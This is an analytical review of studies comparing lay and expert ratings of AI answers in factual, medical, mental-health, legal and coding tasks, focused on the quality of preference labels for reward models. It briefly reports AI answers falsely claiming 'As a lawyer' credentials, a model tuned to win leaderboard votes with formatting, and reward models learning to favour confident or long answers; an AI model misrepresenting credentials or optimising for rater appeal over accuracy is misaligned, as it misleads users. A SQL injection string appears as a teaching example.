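The crowd rated a long answer with several major errors 55 points above a short correct one, equivalent to a 58% win rate. The experts put the short correct answer 137 points ahead, although they too preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short one with none. Since the researchers controlled both the length and the errors, this is experimental evidence that lay raters reward length even when the longer answer is less accurate. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so preferring them isn't a mistake in itself, but it is hard to defend when the detail includes major errors.

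Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, to test whether the crowd had noticed the errors but cared more about detail. On accuracy alone, the crowd rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963. An eight-point lead means winning 51% of the time, so the crowd saw almost no difference. The experts rated them at 787 and 1,040, which would give the correct answer an 81% chance of winning. The crowd also rated long correct answers at 1,056 for accuracy, 93 points above the short correct ones, so length affected their judgement of accuracy far more than the major errors in the short answers did.

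Careless clicking could explain some of the crowd's indifference, since it pulls every rating towards 1,000, but random clicks wouldn't favour the longer answer. The expert ratings are based on few direct comparisons. The 12 types of answer can be paired in 66 ways, so 200 comparisons give only about three per pair, and the Elo method estimates the ratings partly from results against other types. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was very low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

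### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of the answers instead of their length. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others authoritative, and further sets used simple or complex language. Crowd raters from Prolific marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude answers that refused the request.

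| Hidden instruction on tone | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more answers with factual errors and the crowd found fewer. If the researchers were right, the crowd caught at most 57% of the faulty answers in a cautious tone and at most 9% of those in an authoritative one. Complex language had little effect on the crowd, who found errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones.

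The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Their percentages are also consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 answers per instruction, in which case 24.6% would be 14 answers and 12.5% would be six. The instructions changed the content as well as the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. This could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd found more. The experiment therefore supports the idea that confident wording hides errors, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

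A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect judgements of its accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Being off topic does not make an answer false, and raters were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in these answers.

Other crowd raters scored the answers for overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (correlation 0.68). In an earlier round of the study, a factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal did. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human preferences, was more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the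 two models differed in other ways.

### Did the raters check?

None of these studies recorded whether crowd raters looked anything up, so the claim that lay raters don't check facts is inferred from the errors they missed. Pay and timing make it plausible. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to use Wikipedia or Google and paid them 60 pence per pair of answers. The median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, during which the rater had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers.

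Surge AI says Arena's voters skim the answers for two seconds and then click, but offers no timing data. At least some voters are more careful. One commenter in the Hacker News thread reported asking about niche subjects they knew perfectly well, where mistakes were easy to spot.

The evidence that formatting wins votes is also indirect. Surge AI says that bold headings, bullet points and emojis help, and it cites a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for the leaderboard. When asked for the time, that model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. The example suggests what Meta expected voters to like, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of formatting by showing raters the same words with and without it. LMArena's "style control" statistically adjusts its rankings for features such as length and formatting. This can correct a model's position on the leaderboard,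 but it doesn't change the individual votes, so a reward model trained on them could still learn the bias.

If raters miss errors mainly because they don't check, better labels may not require experts. The people who counted as experts in these studies were graduate students, holders of any master's degree and the researchers themselves, and many of the errors, such as one about the area of a cake pan, needed no special training to find. Unlike the Arena voters, the Berkeley students had clear instructions to check the facts and several minutes for each pair, which may have mattered more than their education. Giving crowd raters the same time and instructions would show how much of the gap comes from effort, but none of these studies did this.

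## Medicine and mental health: patients' ratings against clinicians'

Most people can't tell whether two drugs interact, so medicine should show more clearly than basic arithmetic what training adds to a rater's judgement. The studies are hard to combine, however, because they gave raters different tasks. Some collected choices between two answers, which is what a reward model trains on, while others collected ratings of single answers or marks for particular errors. The "patients" are also mostly paid or volunteer participants who read other people's questions.

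### Trust in single answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. The researchers also had the language model GPT-3 answer the questions, and four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then recruited 300 lay participants for three experiments of 100 each. The medical journal *NEJM AI* published a version of the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

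The ratings below come from the second experiment, in which 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. Physicians labelled the AI answers for accuracy, while the lay participants rated them on other scales, and neither group chose between two answers.

| Lay judgement | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
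| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants' ratings of validity, trust and completeness did not differ statistically significantly between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers. Participants rated the high-accuracy answers somewhat above the low-accuracy ones, so their ratings reflected accuracy, but only weakly.

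An answer classed as "low accuracy" was not necessarily wrong, since the class included answers that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" accurate. The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have affected their ratings. Three of them later judged the HealthTap doctors' answers too, and rated the AI answers as clearly less accurate. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source of each answer, found no significant difference in accuracy.

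The doctors' answers are a weak standard of quality, because some contained typing errors or garbled sentences and participants found them harder to understand. Participants were not necessarily wrong to rate a doubtful AI answer as highly as a hasty answer from a doctor. They also called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, which is more worrying, although that figure also depends on the physicians' labels.

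Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, used newer models and had both groups rate the same answers. They took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, and collected an answer to each from three models. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written which. The two groups used different 1-to-5 scales, and again nobody chose a preferred answer.

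| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

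Lay ratings of trustworthiness spanned only 0.15 points across the models, compared with 0.54 for physicians' ratings of accuracy. But when laypeople rated whether an answer gave clear steps to take, their ratings spanned 0.71 points and put the models in the physicians' order, although Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings in general as showing little separation. Lay ratings of ease of understanding reversed that order. What lay ratings can show about quality therefore depends a good deal on the question asked.

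The ratings were also noisy. The researchers measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers. It was 0.49 for the average of five physicians and 0.50 for the average of ten laypeople. A standard formula estimates it at about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single layperson, so one physician's rating would be a poor reference for any of these answers.

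This noise also limits how closely the two groups' averages can match. Even if both panels measured the same quality, reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.50 would still limit their correlation to about 0.5. The correlation between laypeople's trust and physicians' ratings of accuracy was 0.47 for Gemini's answers, close to that limit, but 0.12 for Claude's and 0.03 for ChatGPT's. Each correlation is based on 30 answers and could easily be off by 0.3.

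### Dietitians, psychologists and an AI judge

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked experts and lay users to choose between the same pairs of answers. They wrote 25 prompts about dietetics and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers in their own fields. Ten lay users per field, recruited on Prolific, judged the same pairs. GPT-4 also judged them, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert in the field.

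| How often they agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay users | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

The AI judge was 16 to 20 points closer to the lay users than to the specialists. In MultiPref, where many prompts needed no expertise, Jha found differences of only 4 to 7 points on the pairs where the judge was consistent. The larger gap is consistent with specialists noticing things in their own field that lay users and an AI judge both miss.

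The sample is very small, though. All eight of GPT-4's agreement rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers compared one combined label per group on each of the 25 prompts. In that case, GPT-4 matched the lay users on 20 dietetics pairs and the dietitians on 16, or 17 when it was told to act as an expert. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the groups, but a difference of 20 matches to 16 could easily be due to chance. Their test may have counted every participant's choices separately.

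These rates also don't determine how often lay users and specialists chose the same answer. If each group gave one label per pair and there were no ties, lay users and dietitians could have agreed on anywhere from 44% to 84% of pairs. Agreement would be 84% if the dietitians rejected GPT-4's choice on every pair where the lay users did, and 44% if the two groups never rejected it on the same pair.

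The specialists' explanations show more clearly what training adds. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they likely had based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. Several specialists preferred short answers, and psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm or alarm a client. GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. This resembles crowd raters' preference for length and may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with the lay users more often.

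### Comfort and agreement in emotional support

An answer with no false statements can also do things a clinician would want to know about. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. For each post, the model replied once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers distinguished soothing, which comforts the person, from reframing, which offers another way to see the situation. They were most concerned with endorsing, which means agreeing with the person's account of what caused the problem or who was to blame.

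Two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme and 94 lay adults from Prolific marked whether these behaviours were present in each reply and how strong they were. The two groups had 60 replies in common. The lay participants also rated how helpful each reply was, but nobody chose between two replies.

| Behaviour | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between lay raters | Present according to both experts, and lay majority agreed | Absent according to both experts, and lay majority agreed |
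|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

The agreement figures are a weighted kappa for the experts and an intraclass correlation for the lay raters, which are similar enough for a rough comparison. The experts agreed with each other much more closely than the lay raters did on all three behaviours, but their agreement on endorsing was only moderate, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

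Chi and colleagues emphasise that lay majorities found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both experts had marked, and conclude that lay raters find this behaviour especially hard to detect. The last column makes that conclusion less certain. Lay majorities found a larger share of the soothing, but they also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none. Averaging the lay majorities' rates of agreement with the experts when a behaviour was present and when it was absent gives 73% for endorsing, 74% for reframing and 73% for soothing. By this measure, lay raters detected all three about equally well but were more reluctant to say that a reply endorsed something.

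Combining several people's ratings helped. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with each other on endorsing, but the average of about three of them agreed with the experts' average at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. This doesn't make three laypeople equal to an expert, because averages are less noisy than single ratings, but it shows that low agreement between lay raters doesn't necessarily make their combined label useless.

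Participants rated the replies about equally helpful whether they were written without a role (2.73 out of 4), as a friend (2.87) or as a therapist (2.78). In the full set of about 9,000 replies, AI judges found that the friend endorsed the person's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Helpfulness ratings like these would do little to train a reward model to favour either style. They also don't settle whether it should favour one, since agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response. The experts marked behaviours but did not choose the better reply, so their marks can't be used to reverse a lay preference.

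### The right winner despite missed errors

Raters who miss problems can still choose the right answer. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) show this in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where they collected choices and error marks on the same pairs of answers. They used 70 questions about drug treatment that clinicians had sent to an advice centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Each question had an answer from the centre's physicians and one from ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model.

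Three physicians judged all 70 pairs. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" evaluator had four, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology, had 23. The study therefore compares levels of medical experience and includes no lay raters.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | Found an error in the physicians' answer |
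|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 69 of 70 (99%) | 32 of 70 (46%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| Advanced | 68 of 70 (97%) | 23 of 70 (33%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| Expert | 70 of 70 (100%) | 39 of 70 (56%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa but works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.94 for the preferred answer but 0.49 for whether an answer contained an error, a level they classed as insufficient.

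The expert found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers and the advanced evaluator in 23. The expert therefore found an error in at least 16 answers where the advanced evaluator found none. The advanced evaluator preferred ChatGPT's answer only twice, so on at least 14 of those 16 pairs the expert and the evaluator chose the same winner despite disagreeing about whether ChatGPT's answer contained an error.

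This is possible because an evaluator needs only one good reason to choose a winner, and these answers differed in many ways. All three evaluators gave the physicians' answers a median score of 5 out of 5 for quality of information, and ChatGPT's a 2. That score covered relevance, completeness and usefulness to the clinician as well as scientific validity. The expert found no error in 31 of ChatGPT's answers but still preferred the physicians' answer every time. An evaluator can reject an answer for being vague without noticing a factual error in it, such as ChatGPT's description of tazobactam as a sedative. Tazobactam protects certain antibiotics from bacterial enzymes.

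If the expert was right, almost all of these choices would be correct training labels for a reward model. But a label records only which answer the rater chose, so a model trained on such pairs could learn to prefer relevant, specific answers without learning anything about tazobactam. The missed errors would start to matter when the answers were more alike. If two equally clear and complete answers differ only in that one gives the wrong dose, a rater who doesn't notice the dose has no good reason to prefer either.

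The near-unanimous preferences may also be partly due to the evaluators recognising ChatGPT's answers. They weren't told which answer was which, but they identified ChatGPT's in at least 69 of 70 cases, and they had also co-written the study. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the others, so these physicians, at least, did not favour longer answers. When marking errors, the evaluators sometimes counted omissions, so some of their disagreement may be about what counts as an error.

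### 834 disputed sections

A missed error doesn't prove that a preference is wrong, but how often raters miss errors still matters. Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied this in *Beyond Majority Vote* using MDHJudgments, a dataset of 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, split at line breaks into 4,377 sections. For 140 of the answers, they used a prompt meant to make the chatbot include a factual error.

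Twenty first-pass annotators marked the errors in each section. Six were AI researchers, six were students training for medical professions and eight were medical professionals, so this was not a lay group. They rarely reported an error. Of the sections that had several annotators, only six were unanimously marked as containing one.

Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and assembled a pool of sections where there was some sign of a problem:

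| Reason for inclusion | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed with one another | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| The prompt had asked for an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| First-pass annotators reported an error, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

General practitioners recruited through Prolific adjudicated the whole pool. A separate group of fact-checkers, whom Prolific had tested for their ability to find inaccuracies but not for medical knowledge, judged the same sections using published sources. The table compares the first pass with the medical experts' judgements. Where a section had several judgements, the researchers averaged them so that every section counted equally.

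| First-pass annotator | Medical expert | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Error | 70.3% |
| Error | Error | 14.0% |
| No error | No error | 13.1% |
| Error | No error | 2.6% |

The researchers chose the sections in the first row because something suggested an error, and 389 of them entered the pool because GPT-5 had reported an error that the first pass had not. Most sections that everyone considered correct stayed out. The 70.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of errors that annotators miss or the share of their labels that are wrong. It covers about 586 sections, no more than a third of those that made a factual claim.

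The miss rate is the number of missed errors divided by the total number of errors. Within the pool, that is 70.3/(70.3 + 14.0), or 83%. Cecil and Freedman also calculated that an individual annotator found 21% of the errors, and so missed 79%, in a larger set of 1,730 sections that included those on which the first pass had agreed. Even 79% isn't the true miss rate, because an error that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 noticed usually counts as correct text.

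The adjudicators may also have reported too many errors. They were told that some earlier reviewers had noticed issues with each excerpt. In 65% of their initial judgements, the medical experts found an error. Those who had found none, or who needed more research, then read the earlier comments and reconsidered, with instructions to assume that the comments were correct. This raised the share with an error to 85%, so nearly a quarter of the reported errors depended on comments that the experts had not been asked to verify.

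Some of the apparent misses also come from a difference in the task. The first-pass instructions said checking references wasn't required, but the medical experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Comments about citations appeared on 21% of the sections in which the medical experts found an error.

In the first pass, medical professionals found 12% of the errors that the medical adjudicators later confirmed, students found 22% and AI researchers found 37%. The comparison is rough because the groups read different sections. But the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. This supports the suspicion from the factual studies that looking things up can matter more than a rater's training. The fact-checkers' results are also consistent with it. A first-pass annotator found 20%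 of the errors based on the fact-checkers' verdicts, almost the same share as based on the medical experts' verdicts.

The researchers repeated the exercise on 124 sections from MedExpert, a dataset that experts had already annotated for errors, and the second expert review both added and removed many errors. GPT-5 had reported errors in 65 sections that the original labels treated as correct, and medical adjudicators found an error in 51 of them (78%). In the other 59, the original annotators had marked an error but GPT-5 had not, and the adjudicators found no error in 27 (46%). Some of these reversals reflect a different definition of error, since MedExpert's annotators concentrated on errors that could cause clinical harm.

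### How 81% agreement can mean almost nothing

In MDHJudgments, two medical experts independently adjudicated 114 of the 834 sections. They agreed on 92 (81%), both finding an error in 90 and no error in two. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.27.

The two figures are compatible because the experts said "error" so often. They did so in 202 of their 228 verdicts, or 88.6%. Two people who ignored the text and said "error" at random 88.6% of the time would both say it on 78.5% of sections and both say "no error" on 1.3%. They would agree on about 80%. Alpha measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the real experts covered:

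alpha ≈ (0.807 − 0.797)/(1 − 0.797) ≈ 0.05

(The 0.797 includes a small correction for sample size.) Knowing one expert's verdict also barely helps predict the other's. An expert reported an error 89% of the time when the other did, and 85% of the time when the other did not.

A low alpha doesn't prove that the experts were guessing, however. They considered few sections in the pool correct, so they had little opportunity to show that they could tell correct sections from incorrect ones. The Hannover study shows how much the balance of labels can affect alpha. Its alpha of 0.94 for preferences matches a calculation that records the winner as answer A or answer B, with the answers in random order, so that each wins about half the time. If the same choices are recorded as "physician" or "ChatGPT", nearly every label is "physician", and alpha falls to about −0.01 although the evaluators still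 agree on 67 of the 70 pairs.

This also limits the correction for expert error described earlier, which is based on how often two experts agree. At 81% agreement, the correction implies that each medical expert is wrong on about 11% of sections. But it assumes that experts err equally often on correct and incorrect text, and the data from this pool can't show whether they do. Two experts who reported an error in nearly nine out of ten sections, regardless of the text, would also have agreed about 81% of the time.

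## Law and programming: what has been compared and what has not

In medicine and mental health, several studies had specialists and lay people judge the same answers. There is much less research of this kind in law and programming. Searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which lawyers and lay people chose between the same pairs of AI legal answers, and none in which experienced developers and less qualified raters chose between the same pairs of programs. There is therefore no overturn rate to report for either field.

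Measuring how often experts overturn lay people's labels requires labels from both groups on the same pairs, as in MultiPref. Many studies collect labels only from experts, and others only from lay people, so each study shows one group's preferences.

Comparing the two groups' totals doesn't show how often lawyers overturn lay people's labels. If lay people prefer an AI's answer to a lawyer's on 70 of 100 pairs, and lawyers prefer it on 75 of the same pairs, the lawyers could be overturning between five and 55 of the lay labels. If the totals come from different pairs, they put no limit on the overturn rate.

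### Confidence in legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected only lay ratings in *Objection Overruled!*. They wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts in a Reddit forum. For each question, they obtained one answer from ChatGPT-4o and one from a lawyer who specialised in the area. UK residents recruited on Prolific each read one answer per question, nine from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

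| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants didn't know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, and the second experiment replicated this result. The differences are small on a nine-point scale. If the differences follow a bell curve across participants, about 71% of people in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave ChatGPT's advice the higher average rating. When the source was shown, the difference was no longer significant, but there is only weak evidence that showing it changed people's preference.

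In a third experiment, 110 new participants judged whether an AI or a lawyer had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they had a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants in the first two experiments may therefore have recognised some of the sources. In those experiments, three of ChatGPT's answers also opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third. These false credentials may have raised the AI's ratings.

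The lawyers' answers were longer than ChatGPT's, averaging 170 words against 124, so length doesn't explain the preference. ChatGPT's answers were harder to read by a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit users, found that some people act on AI legal advice because it resembles a lawyer's and reassures them, while a minority compare the answers of several models.

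### A preference, but not yet an error

No lawyer checked the advice in these experiments for accuracy. One question came from someone whose council had refused planning permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the building is listed or is in a protected area such as a national park.

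If the lawyer was right, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. A participant who knew nothing about planning law would have had little chance of noticing. But the lawyer wrote that answer without seeing ChatGPT's, so it doesn't establish which of the two was better. To show that the participants made an error, someone would have to establish that the advice they felt more confident in was worse. Schneiders and colleagues recommend such a check as future work.

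A lawyer's answer is not necessarily better than an AI model's. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had 16 American law professors write 40 questions that students might ask about contract law. The professors answered the questions themselves, then compared their colleagues' answers with those of AI models without knowing the source. The researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. The professors preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers.

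Only experts gave these labels, and explaining contract law to students is different from advising someone about a fence. Still, the result makes it quite possible that lawyers would have agreed with many of the lay preferences for ChatGPT, but we can't tell without their labels on the same answers.

In some studies with only lay raters, the raters score accuracy directly. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025) had 100 users rate the accuracy of answers from four AI systems. Such ratings measure how accurate the answers seemed to users, and a user who needs legal advice is usually in a poor position to judge whether an answer is correct.

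### What lawyers notice, and how far they agree

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), examiners marked judgments that several AI models wrote in an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. They gave every model zero for its use of legal provisions, but high marks for style and language. A lay reader can appreciate the style, but has to know or look up the law to see that a judgment relies on the wrong provisions.

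Lawyers have biases too. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated short and long versions of a debt document, labelled as written by a person or an AI. They rated the documents labelled as human-written more correct. An expert who knows which answer came from an AI may therefore overturn a lay label for that reason alone. The participants also generally preferred the longer version, so the preference for length isn't limited to lay people.

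Agreement between lawyers varies with the task. For *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, three legal experts independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores correlated at 0.70 but typically differed by about two points, so a single expert could easily misrank two answers whose true quality differs by one point. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates judged which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge, for 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but one put Gemini 3 Pro clearly below every other model, while the other put it about level with two of them.

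Lawyers do much better when the difference in quality is deliberate. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce an excellent, a good and an intermediate version of the same legal work. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports that the ranking derived from lawyers' choices between two versions had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended ranking. When lawyers scored the work against a rubric, the correlation was only 0.15. This is encouraging for using preference pairs to collect expert judgement, although real pairs often differ less clearly.

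### Near misses in law

A few studies gave lawyers and lay people the same legal material without asking them to choose between AI answers. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), participants tried to predict a hidden contract term. Lay people were right 55% of the time, a little over twice the chance rate. Law students did only marginally better, but predicting what a contract is likely to contain is a different task from noticing that an answer misstates the law.

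*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on an earlier survey in which lay people and legal professionals answered identical questions about contracts. Most AI models that answered these questions in the role of a person came closer to the lay answers than to the professionals' answers. AI judges also agreed more with lay raters than with experts in MultiPref and in the dietetics and mental health study. But the contract survey covered fairness, consent and enforceability, not the quality of a chatbot's reply.

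*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) came closer to relabelling. The researchers gave four specialist attorneys ten chatbot conversations each, showed them the label the researchers had assigned to each conversation, and asked whether the scoring rules had been applied correctly. The attorneys gave written opinions on the advice instead of choosing between answers, so their reviews can explain what is wrong with an answer but can't be used to calculate an overturn rate. Seeing the labels may also have made the attorneys less likely to disagree.

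### Two programs that pass the same tests

Programming seems easier to check, because a developer can run the code against unit tests, which compare its output with the expected result. The tests serve as an answer key only for the cases that somebody thought to include. Suppose that a user asks for a Python function that looks up a customer's email address by surname, for use in a website's search box. One model writes:

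```python
def find_email(db, surname):
    query = f"SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = '{surname}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Another writes:

```python
def find_email(db, surname):
    query = "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (surname,)).fetchall()
```

The tests search for "Smith", who is in the database, and "Jones", who isn't. Both functions return the right result each time. A rater without programming experience might call it a tie or prefer the first version, which shows more clearly what happens to the surname.

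An experienced developer would reject the first version at once. It pastes whatever the visitor types into the database command, so a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every customer and receives every email address. The second version passes the text separately, so the database treats it as a surname. The first version also fails on the surname O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text too early. A test with that name would have exposed the fault, but only if someone had thought to include it.

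Other faults are harder to test for. A program that repeats the same calculation in ten places may work until a colleague updates only nine of them. A model asked to correct one line may rewrite the whole file, which may then pass every test but take an hour to review. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that developers judging code edits gave more weight to clarity than AI judges did. The AI judges focused on whether the model had made the requested change.

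### Experts' disagreements about working code

Unlike the choice between those two functions, many choices between working programs have no right answer. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability, but not in correctness. They recruited 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds. Three of them judged each pair on a six-point scale from strongly preferring one snippet to strongly preferring the other.

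Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. The difference was smallest for readability (1.49) and largest for commenting (1.93). Two people choosing points on this scale uniformly at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The comparison is rough because the experts' ratings weren't spread quite so evenly, but one expert's rating of commenting is evidently little help in predicting another's.

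These figures don't show how often experts chose opposite winners, because two slight preferences in opposite directions differ by only one point, while a slight and a strong preference for the same snippet differ by two. The figures do show that an expert who reverses a lay label on code may be correcting a mistake, as with the search function, or may prefer fewer comments. A relabelling study would need to record the reason for each reversal.

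### Specialists without generalists in HelpSteer3-Preference

The main public source of specialist preferences for code is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 40,476 comparisons. It includes 8,857 for code and 4,918 for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The contractor Scale AI recruited the annotators for both. Code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and STEM annotators needed a relevant degree. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

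Generalists didn't judge the code pairs, because annotators in the general, STEM and multilingual groups were told to skip any task that involved writing or understanding non-trivial code. Wang and colleagues describe a separate group of annotators for STEM and don't mention any STEM pairs that generalists also judged. The code and STEM labels therefore come only from experts and can't show how often a generalist would have chosen differently. The data don't allow this comparison for law either, because all annotators had to skip requests for legal advice.

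The dataset's agreement figures can't be used to correct for expert error, because the correction needs the agreement rate before any labels are removed. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.897 for code, 0.894 for STEM and 0.896 for general prompts. But they first kept only the three labels that agreed best on each pair, then dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five engineers rate a pair −3, −2, +1, +2 and +2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The filter keeps the last three ratings, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the second answer, although two of the five engineers preferred the first.

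The guidelines also included an instruction for engineers to consider whether the code had enough comments, which was the question Mokhova and colleagues' experts disagreed on most. A shared rule can make labels more consistent without making them a better guide to what developers in general want.

Developers still train reward models on these labels. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined them with three other datasets and kept only the pairs on which a large language model agreed with the existing label. This probably removed some mistakes, but any that the model shared with the annotators remained.

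### Novices and missed errors

*Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) contains the closest comparison of programmers with different experience, though both groups were beginners. Five people with one year of programming experience and five with three years rated AI explanations of bugs in 30 programs. The less experienced group gave higher ratings on all five criteria, including accuracy. The more experienced group distinguished more sharply between open-source and closed-source models, especially on conciseness and relevance.

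Higher ratings alone wouldn't affect a preference label, because adding a point to both explanations' scores doesn't change which one wins. The sharper distinctions might affect it, but the raters scored each explanation separately, and with five people in each group, one unusually strict rater could account for much of the difference.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023), an older study, compared programmers' judgements with a check for errors. The check found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from a programming forum. Participants in the user study preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in them 39% of the time. The error rate is out of date, and neither of the other figures is an overturn rate, because the 35% counts choices and the 39% counts missed errors.

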